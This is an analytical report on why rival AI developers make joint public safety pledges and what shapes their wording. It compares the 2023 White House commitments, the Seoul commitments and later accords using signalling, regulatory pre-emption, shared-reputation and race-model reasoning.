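# What drives the content of joint public safety commitments among AI developers

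## What is a joint safety commitment, and which ones have AI developers made?

A joint safety commitment, or joint pledge, is a public promise about safety that two or more competing AI developers sign or issue together as a single text. The practice began to spread in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), gave the White House eight promises about how they would test, secure and explain their models. Rival developers have made at least seven more pledges since. In the latest, from December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to weaknesses that their researchers had found in the encryption that protects the internet.

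A company that signs a joint pledge is called a signatory. Most pledges also have a convener, the government or other body that brings the signatories together and often helps draft the text. The signatories compete for the same customers and researchers, so it isn't obvious why they would promise anything together. It also isn't obvious why some pledges include dates and conditions while others state little more than good intentions.

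### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Most of the pledges concern frontier models, which are AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Conveners have defined the threshold differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the White House changed its definition. In July 2023, its commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September, when eight more companies signed, it changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that trailed the leaders could have signed the July version and had no covered model for years, but the September version would have covered its next improved model.

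A safety framework is one company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It then lists the security measures and release limits the company will apply once a model reaches that threshold. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

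### How a joint pledge differs from its neighbours

A joint pledge has a single text that no signatory can change for the others, whereas a company writes its own safety framework and can revise it alone. A pledge can require its signatories to have frameworks. For example, each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish one. The pledge specified which questions a framework had to answer, and each company then chose its own thresholds.

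Standards from trade associations also differ from joint pledges. An association writes technical rules through its committees, and members follow them because they belong to the association or want its certificate. The leading American developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Wang and colleagues. A testing guideline from the Forum would be a joint pledge only if the companies also signed it in their own names. China's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 count as a joint pledge because the companies signed individually, even though an industry alliance brought them together.

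A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees. California's Senate Bill 53 covers almost the same document as the Seoul commitments. Under the passage that METR quotes, a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" make following the company's own policy a legal duty. The Seoul signatories also promised to adhere to their frameworks, but no regulator or court enforces that promise. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 isn't legally binding either. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

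The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one borderline case. Companies choose whether to sign it, as with a joint pledge, but it exists to guide compliance with a statute, the EU's AI Act, so the table below leaves it out.

### The pledges so far

| Date | Pledge | Convener | Signatories | Subject | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2023 White House commitments | US government | 7, later 16 | Testing, security and public trust | None |
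| 16 February 2024 | Munich accord on elections | None named; companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference | 20, later 27 | AI-generated content that deceives voters | None, but tied to the elections of 2024 |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16, later 20 | Severe risks from frontier models | The AI summit in France, February 2025 |
| December 2024 | China's AI Safety Commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China | 17 | Safety testing, data security and transparency | None known |
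| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Indian government | At least 11 | Data on how people use AI; testing in more languages | The next AI summit (Geneva, 2027), for the usage data |
| 27 August 2026 | Cyber-defence letter | None; OpenAI published it | More than 100, later more than 150 | AI-enabled cyberattacks | None |
| 29 September 2026 | 2026 accord | White House | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | 31 December 2026 for safety teams and auditors, announced that month |
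| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI statement | None | 2 | Weaknesses in widely used encryption | First half of 2027 |

This list is not complete. Wang and colleagues also mention other voluntary measures, including a Canadian code on generative AI and 2024 White House commitments against image-based sexual abuse.

Joint commitments tend to gain signatories after they are announced. The White House added eight companies in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, once it had its own AI product. The Munich accord launched with eight companies on stage and twelve others signing on, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Munich Security Conference's page on *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* gives a later total of 27. Several of these signatories, such as TikTok and X, mattered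 mainly because fake videos spread on their platforms. In February 2025, days before the French summit that served as the deadline, the Seoul list gained the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

Three of the eight do not quite fit the word "safety" or the word "pledge". In the New Delhi commitments, companies promise to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promise to improve the testing of models in neglected languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists eleven participating firms and gives the next summit as the date for publishing the usage data. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili is partly a safety measure, because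 safeguards need to work in languages other than English. But *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complaining that risks ranging from child safety to loss of control were widely discussed in the corridors and left out of the official outcome. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

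The cyber-defence letter is mostly an appeal to others. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists actions for every organisation, security companies and governments before those for frontier AI companies, which should provide "significant funding", training and responsible access to their models. Developers that sign in effect agree to this, but no signatory names a sum or a date. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) counted more than 100 companies backing the letter on the day of its release, besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150 organisations besides OpenAI, including major banks. Most of them do not compete with OpenAI in building models.

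By contrast, two direct rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, issued the statement on encryption without a convener, although they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They released it on a Saturday, as Anews reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic identify vulnerabilities in internet encryption systems* (2026). Much of the statement describes what the two companies have already done, but it belongs in the table because one sentence commits both to moving their own systems to new encryption by a stated time.

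The 2026 accord, signed by six companies, fits the definition. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The deadlines came later. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month.

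Sixteen companies from three continents accepted a deadline in Seoul, so the table does not show that only small groups accept deadlines.

### A test of specificity

Specificity is how far a text commits its signatories to something that an outsider could recognise as done or not done. Five questions measure it, with one point for each yes:

1. Does the text name an action?
2. Does it name the systems covered?
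3. Does it give a date?
4. Does it state what would prove completion?
5. Does it set a response to a trigger, of the form "if this happens, we will do that"?

The test and scores below are this report's own. Two of the questions resemble Wang and colleagues' recommendation that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A sentence gets credit for definitions elsewhere in the same document.

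One sentence in the 2023 White House commitments begins, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", and goes on to privacy, the protection of children and the proactive management of risk. It states aims without specifying actions, so a company could advance safety research by hiring one more researcher or five hundred. It also gives no date, proof or trigger. It scores one out of five because the document's general scope clause, read generously, supplies the systems covered. When Wang and colleagues tried to check this promise, they had to break it into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company takes steps to protect children, which almost any company can say it does.

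The Seoul commitments contain a much more precise sentence, in which the signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". This gives both an action, publication, and a date, the summit. The systems are frontier models, which the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Publication also provides the proof, because anyone can look for the document. The sentence scores four because it lacks only a trigger.

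The encryption statement scores slightly lower, at three. It sets a firm date, "the first half of 2027", and names a specific action on specific systems, which is moving the companies' own systems to new encryption. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how outsiders would know the move was complete, and they attach no condition to it.

Triggers are rare, and the best-known one is also in the Seoul text. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in any of the eight pledges, but it scores only three, for the action, the systems and the trigger, one fewer than the promise to publish a document. A high score means only that people could agree on whether the company had kept its word. The test does not measure how much a promise requires of a company or who controls the terms.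 Each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and a company that sets them high enough may never meet the condition.

### What it means for a pledge to last

Durability is how long developers keep a promise in force, avoid weakening it, and act on it. They can fail at any one of these while doing the other two.

Whether a commitment is still in force depends partly on when it was meant to end. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The Munich accord covered a single year's elections. The two developers will have fulfilled their encryption promise once they finish moving their systems to new encryption. None of these endings would count as a failure. A commitment can also survive a change of government, as the 2023 commitments did when President Biden's successor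 rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

The weakening of a joint commitment is easy to spot when the text is rewritten, but much harder when a company reinterprets it. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. A signatory can therefore loosen a threshold in its own safety framework without any change to the joint pledge, so checking whether the Seoul commitments have weakened requires reading the frameworks as well.

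Whether companies still act on a promise is often the hardest part to observe. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no mechanism in 2023 to monitor what the signatories did. An agreement can also remain in place while companies do little to carry it out. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four large developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British government test their models before release, but three of them had not given it access by late April 2024.

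### Three candidate explanations

Three factors may explain why some pledges are specific and lasting while others are neither. The first is salience, the attention that the public, the press and politicians give an issue at a given time. Companies would promise most about the risk that is in the news, then neglect the promise when coverage moves on. The second is disagreement among the signatories. Any company can refuse to sign, so the text would include only what the most reluctant of them will accept. The third is enforcement design, meaning who checks whether a promise is kept, with what information, and what follows if it is not. Companies would adjust what they promise to the chance that someone will catch them breaking it and penalize them.

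## Why would rival companies make a promise together?

A developer can test its models carefully without telling anyone, and if it wants credit, it can publish its own promise. When it signs the same text as its competitors, it shares the credit and gives up control of the wording. Research on joint promises in other industries suggests four motives. A company may want to show outsiders that it is careful, head off a law, protect a reputation it shares with its rivals, or make sure those rivals also pay for safety. One company can have several motives at once. These motives lead to different predictions about the wording, so outsiders, who can't observe them directly, can look for evidence of them in the text of a pledge.

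### Showing that a company is careful

Customers and governments can't see how carefully a developer works, and every developer has a reason to claim to be very careful. Employers have the same problem with job applicants. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants get no education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and more productive ones get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. The employer then judges every applicant correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. This works because education costs the more productive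 applicants less; if it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. Suppose that signing brings a company a benefit of 10 in trust and political goodwill. Keeping the promise costs 4 for a careful company, which already runs most of the tests, and 15 for a careless one, which would have to delay its products. The careful company gains 6 by signing and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful company signs. If the promise is so loose that keeping it costs either company only 1, both gain 9 and sign, and outsiders can't tell from the signatures which company is careful. A statement that costs nothing, so that careful and careless companies can make it equally easily, is called cheap talk.

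This example assumes that a company keeps its promise once it has signed. A careless company could also sign and then break its word. What it does depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone catches the breach multiplied by the loss that follows. With the costs of 4 and 15, there are three possibilities:

| Expected penalty for a breach | Careful company | Careless company |
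|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Signs and breaks the promise | Signs and breaks the promise |
| Between 4 and 10 | Signs and keeps the promise | Signs and breaks the promise |
| Above 10 | Signs and keeps the promise | Does not sign |

If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of catching a breach, the loss from being caught must exceed 40, four times the value of signing, to deter the careless company from signing. In the middle row, outsiders can learn about the companies from what they do after signing, but not from the list of signatories.

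The political scientist Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can tie their hands, by speaking so publicly that audiences at home will punish them for backing down, or sink costs, by spending on something up front, such as mobilising troops. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and added two more. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret, come up front, but the company can earn them back. The brief classes public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, so their credibility depends on whether anyone will penalise a company for backing down.

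Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos Preview model was closer to a sunk cost. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page description of the model but withheld the model from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare. The company acted alone, and it gave up sales immediately, whether or not anyone later checked on its promises.

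Statements can carry some information even when making them has no direct consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. It proves that the sender will in effect report only the range in which the fact falls, and that communication improves as the two sides' interests move closer together. Suppose a regulator wants to match its strictness to a model's danger, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company wants strictness 0.1 lower than that. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because the regulator would expect it to understate the danger. It can convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.7, and the regulator responds with 0.35 or 0.85, the middle of each range. A company whose model sits exactly at 0.7 would like strictness of 0.6,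 which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the two sides' interests coincided, the company could report the exact figure, but if they were directly opposed, its words would convey nothing, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain. Companies that mostly, but not entirely, share the public's interest in safety would therefore tend to speak in broad terms.

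Still, signing the same promises as its rivals is an odd way for a company to stand out as careful. The record of the 2023 White House commitments supports this objection. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises, and the scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, so the public could evidently learn little from a signature alone. The effort needed to keep the promises also depended on more than how careful a company was. One promise concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so that promise required little of them whatever their attitude to safety.

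However, Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, so outsiders may have learned something from when a company signed, even if not from whether it signed. The six highest scorers all signed in the first round, but they also all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and large developers have more to publish. Spence also limited his argument to markets where each person appears too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Leading AI developers are few, and they sign pledges repeatedly. If one breaks its word, nobody may believe it next time, and that risk gives even a vague promise some credibility.

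### Heading off a law

People who want a law must inform themselves, organise and lobby for it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which companies exploit the effort this takes. They volunteer part of what a law would require, which leaves the public with too little to gain from fighting for the rest.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 70, the law would add only 30, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The companies avoid having to provide the last 30 of safety, and the public avoids the cost of the campaign. If organising becomes easier and the campaign costs only 10, the companies have to provide 90 to prevent it. The model therefore predicts that companies restrain themselves more as the threat of regulation grows.

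Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They reasoned that people who already belong to a group are easier to mobilise, so they used rising membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of a law. They found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. This measure is indirect, because a place with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and a company might respond to them instead of to the prospect of a law. The study also measured emissions, which are harder to fake than promises, and a pledge can only head off a law if the people who might campaign for one believe it.

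In AI, the threat of regulation has been real at times, but erratic. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asked developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Companies would have little reason to shorten a voluntary test if they expected to ignore it or saw no chance of it becoming mandatory. Three months after the order, six of them signed the 2026 accord.

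A company hoping to prevent a law could still have signed the 2023 White House commitments, even though they last until regulation arrives and so seem to treat a law as the next step. The clause that says this sets no date and does not oblige anyone to support the regulations, so a company could sign and then lobby against the law that would replace its promise. On this reading, the clause places very little burden on a signatory and lets the government present the pledge as a beginning.

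Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the pre-emption model, also supplied the best objection to it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government gives companies good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. He showed that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out a pollution tax, rather than a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation, as earlier work had held. On this view, companies sign because a law is unlikely, and the government convenes them because it has no stronger option. In 2023 the White House could convene seven companies, but it could not pass a statute without Congress. Both accounts predict that no law will follow a pledge, so the absence of a law doesn't show which is right. Better evidence would be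 whether pledges become more demanding when legislation looks likely, as the pre-emption model implies.

Some companies may want regulation. In a study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) list motives from earlier research, including the hope of prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A developer with a large safety staff could gain from a pledge that later became law, because smaller competitors would have to hire one too. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), points out that airlines' voluntary safety practices later formed the basis for federal aviation rules.

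### Protecting a shared reputation

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety institute described each plant operator as a hostage of all the others. Outsiders who can't tell good companies from bad ones may punish the whole industry for one company's mistake. Barnett and King quote the chairman's remark in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), where they measure this effect in the American chemical industry.

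They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 for accidents at chemical plants and refineries. They excluded accidents that hurt nobody and accidents that coincided with other important company news. They also excluded the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in India killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, because it was so extreme. That left 92 accidents. For each one, they compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days against what movements in the wider market would have predicted.

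Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%. It became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association introduced a safety and outreach programme called Responsible Care. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so for a few years an accident at a competitor's plant was nearly as bad for shareholders as one at their own company.

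Barnett and King also found that accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry after the programme began. But members were no better protected than non-members against accidents at other companies. This counts against signalling as the explanation, at least in chemicals. If investors had taken membership as a sign of a safer company, members' shares would have fallen less than non-members' after an accident elsewhere. Barnett and King think the programme worked by informing people, through plant tours, advertising and quick explanations after accidents, and it may have worked without making the plants any safer.

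The timing leaves some doubt, because memories of Bhopal were fading anyway as the programme took hold. To check for this, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their calculations and found that it had no significant effect. However, one version of that measure overlaps so much with the split between the years before and after Bhopal that the two are hard to separate.

The bigger difficulty is that companies that had never joined also benefited. Staying out should then have been more attractive, since a non-member gets the protection without the burdens of membership. Barnett and King don't resolve this, but they mention one suggestion, that chemical companies are one another's best customers and can put pressure on suppliers who refuse to take part. The problem is less severe in frontier AI because there are so few leading developers. A company with half the industry's reputation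 at stake has reason to protect it even if nobody helps, unlike one with a hundredth. Shared reputation is therefore a more plausible motive for the two-company statement on encryption than for a letter with more than 150 signatories.

AI companies may share a reputation even though the public knows the leading developers by name. Carmakers also have well-known brands, yet an earlier study that Barnett and King cite found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. An AI company might still profit from a rival's accident, since a customer who hears that one chatbot has leaked private data can switch to another. But legislators have even less reason than investors to distinguish between companies, because they usually write one law for a whole industry. If AI developers do fear for a shared reputation, they probably worry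 most about their standing with legislators.

### Making sure that rivals pay too

Safety work takes time and money, and a company that does it while its rivals don't may lose customers to them. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company would rather all of them be careful than none, but each does best if it cuts corners while the others are careful. A company might therefore gladly promise to slow down if it could be sure its competitors would too. Of the four motives, this is the most direct reason to sign jointly.

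Some promises that companies made alone seem to have failed under competition. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes that the company cited competition and the state of the world when it removed the promise in early 2025. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, a critical commentary from 2026, Savine gives a similar reason for Anthropic's decision to drop a core safety commitment, which is that less careful rivals would otherwise win. Blaming competitors is convenient for a company that wants to change course, so neither case proves that a joint promise would have held.

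*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a race to work out when such a promise could hold. Two companies compete over many rounds to reach a technical goal that brings a large prize. Each works either safely or unsafely, and in the main version of the model it keeps the same approach throughout. Safe work is slower and costs extra, but if an unsafe company wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

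The following payoffs per round use the paper's own settings and a 50% chance of disaster:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Safe companies need 100 rounds to reach the prize of 10,000, so it is worth 100 per round to them. When two safe companies compete, each gets half of that plus half of a market worth 4 per round, minus 1 for the cost of safety, which makes 51. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast but has an even chance of losing everything in a disaster. Against a safe rival, it wins the whole prize, now worth 150 per round, and takes 2.4 of the market, which averages 76.2 after the risk of disaster. The safe rival gets no prize and has 0.6 left from the market after paying for safety. Two unsafe companies each get half of the faster prize and half of the market, which makes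 77, or 38.5 on average after the risk of disaster. A company therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

The chance of disaster determines whether there is a dilemma. With these settings, if the chance is below about 33%, the two companies combined do better by racing. If it is above about 78%, each company individually does better by being cautious. Between these values, the companies race although they would jointly prefer not to.

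Han and colleagues then let the companies make a deal before the race. Each can offer to commit to working safely, and the deal takes effect only if both agree. A company that refuses can work unsafely without penalty, but one that commits and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down. The sanction is imposed either by the other company, which slows itself down somewhat in doing so, or by an outside institution. The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that copied whichever strategies earned the most and occasionally tried something new, and calculated which strategies would prevail in the long run.

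When the risk was low, the companies that prevailed refused to commit and raced openly. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the companies that prevailed committed, kept their word and punished cheats. They were careful only with partners who had also committed and raced against everyone else, so nobody could exploit them by refusing to sign. At higher risks, companies worked safely without needing an agreement.

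Commitments therefore did better than no rule in the middle range. This held even when punishing a company that broke its promise slowed the punisher just as much, although some companies then signed and cheated. Safe work became more common when punishing others slowed the punisher less. Han and colleagues also compared commitments with a blanket rule, which punished unsafe work whether or not a company had made a promise. If the sanction slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, the blanket rule made companies careful even where the risk was low and racing would have left them better off overall. If the sanction was inefficient, much unsafe work continued in the middle range, and voluntary commitments reduced it further. The advantage of commitments over a blanket rule matters most when a regulator can't tell how risky a technology is, because companies in a low-risk race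 can decline to sign.

That conclusion depends on the model's definition of a good outcome. In the model, a disaster destroys the winner's gains but harms nobody else, so racing is the better choice even at a 30% chance of disaster. Frontier AI pledges mostly concern harm to other people, such as attacks with biological weapons. If that harm is included, society should want companies to race in fewer situations, and a blanket rule looks better.

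Sanctions are another problem, because an AI developer has no obvious way to slow down a competitor that has broken a pledge. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might serve as a sanction, though somebody would have to detect the cheating. Formal penalties between competitors raise legal problems, since antitrust law in many industries forbids trade bodies to control and sanction their members, as Barnett and King point out. An outside institution could impose the penalties instead, and in the model this worked about as well. The agreement in the model also has only two parties, whereas twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. In the basic race without commitments, the range in which each company is careful out of self-interest disappears as the number of racers grows. Larger groups therefore need an agreement more, but the paper leaves agreements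 among many companies to future work.

### What each motive predicts about the wording

Assurance requires the most precise text. A company that will be careful only while its rivals are careful has to know when they stop, so it should want a named action, a date and proof of completion. It should also want to be released from the promise if the others break it. The strongest promise in the Seoul commitments is not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds, and it applies whatever competitors do. Either assurance was not the main motive in Seoul, or the signatories did not expect to have to act on that promise soon.

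Signalling also favours precise promises, because outsiders must be able to recognise a breach. But it predicts few signatories too, since a precise and demanding promise should keep careless companies away. Cheap talk is the better description when companies with very different practices all sign a loosely worded text, as they did in 2023.

Companies that want to head off a law could make strong or weak promises, depending on whom they have to satisfy. Experienced campaigners will look for dates and evidence. A government that can't pass a law and wants something to announce may settle for less, so Lyon's account predicts weak promises from the start. Fear of lawsuits also encourages weak promises. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies normally do, and Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments can come to define that standard. He counts this as an advantage of pledges,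 but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to add words such as "generally" and "as appropriate".

A company concerned about shared reputation would be vague about how it builds its models and precise about what it tells the public. The Seoul text partly fits, since its most specific sentence is a promise to publish a framework by a given summit. A desire for assurance about rivals could also explain that promise, because competitors can read a published framework too. The two motives are easier to tell apart when material stays private. A company that only wants to calm the public has little reason to let outsiders inspect its unpublished work, while one that wants to know what its rivals are doing would accept inspection if they did too. The outside auditors in the 2026 accord are therefore hard to explain by reputation alone, unless the White House wanted them.

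## How much of the text comes from the government that convenes the companies?

A pledge is evidence of its signatories' motives only to the extent that they chose its wording. The government that convenes them might choose the subjects and write the text itself, or it might collect what the leading developers already do and publish that as a promise. Four pledges help in comparing these two accounts because they have different conveners but many of the same signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the 2023 White House, Seoul and New Delhi commitments. Three signatories of China's pledge also signed the Seoul commitments.

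Conveners seldom explain who drafted what. One exception is the Dumfries House Principles, which several leading developers accepted in December 2026 after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that they were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States. For the four pledges here, the best evidence of who drafted them is how their wording compares with what governments and companies had published before.

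### The White House, July and September 2023

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees;
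4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House treated the list of commitments as its own work. It announced that it had "secured" them, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints them as a list that the White House originally published. O'Brien and Miller reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards* that the White House had also consulted a number of other countries about the commitments. In its introduction, the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which few companies would volunteer to write in a document they were signing.

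But some of the details seem to have come from the companies. A signatory could meet the fourth promise by adding its AI systems to its "existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for finding security flaws. Under the third, companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which a developer would probably do anyway. The fifth exempts the default voices of AI assistants from any duty to mark AI-generated sound. Amazon and Google both sell voice assistants, and officials seem unlikely to have thought of that exemption unprompted.

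The July scope clause also suited the signatories, because it covered only models beyond the "current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market, so everything the seven companies were selling was exempt. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the clause also seemed to leave out systems narrower than GPT-4, however capable they were at one task.

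The eight companies that joined in September were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), switched to each signatory's own best model as the benchmark. This change mattered most to the new companies because most of them were not trying to overtake GPT-4.

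Suppose a single number could measure capability. The best model on the market scores 100, and a trailing company's best model scores 60.

| New model | July scope | September scope |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's next flagship, scoring 110 | Covered | Covered |
| The trailing company's next flagship, scoring 75 | Not covered | Covered |
| A cheaper model from the leader, scoring 90 | Not covered | Not covered |

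Nothing changes for the leading company, but the trailing company now has to test its new flagship, protect its weights and publish a report on it. The September scope doesn't track danger well, because it covers the model that scores 75 and leaves out the one that scores 90. The September clause also introduced a gap by comparing a new model with the best the company has *produced*, while the July clause compared it with *released* models. Under a literal reading, a company could keep its strongest model in-house and release a slightly weaker one without that release being covered.

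The companies that joined in September also got softer wording in other places. The September text recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development. It requires attention to biological, cyber and other dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and it makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts. These changes suit firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, which handle other organisations' data under contract. The White House may have insisted on wider coverage while the new signatories, or officials anticipating their objections, narrowed the duties. The subjects of the eight promises stayed the same, so the new signatories evidently had little influence over them.

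### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments organised their text around three outcomes. Companies would manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be transparent with outsiders. The first outcome contains most of the substance. Under it, a company assesses a model's risks, sets risk thresholds, and explains how it will stay below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. Finally, the company promises to halt a model that no safeguard can make safe.

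Three of the sixteen signatories already had policies with this structure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out releasing a model if its risk was still "high" after safeguards, and developing it further if the remaining risk was "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It named "critical capability levels" that would require stronger protection, and allowed for pausing development or deployment if that protection wasn't ready.

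Before the Seoul summit, company policies already contained thresholds, safeguards linked to those thresholds, and the promise to stop. The Seoul text keeps this common structure but leaves out the companies' actual thresholds, which differed too much to merge.

The text recorded existing practice at three companies, but most of the other thirteen signatories had no comparable policy. Samsung and the Emirati company G42, for example, would have to write one within nine months. This made the convener more useful than if it had only written down what every company already did, because competitors had no obvious way to make one another adopt such policies.

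The governments' contribution is easiest to see in the passages about governments. Under these passages, companies should set thresholds with input from their home governments, align them with international agreements, and share with trusted outsiders what they can't publish. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The conveners were thus asking companies to set their own thresholds while negotiating shared ones among themselves. The deadline, a summit in France, probably came from the governments too, since a company choosing its own date would have had little reason to pick that one.

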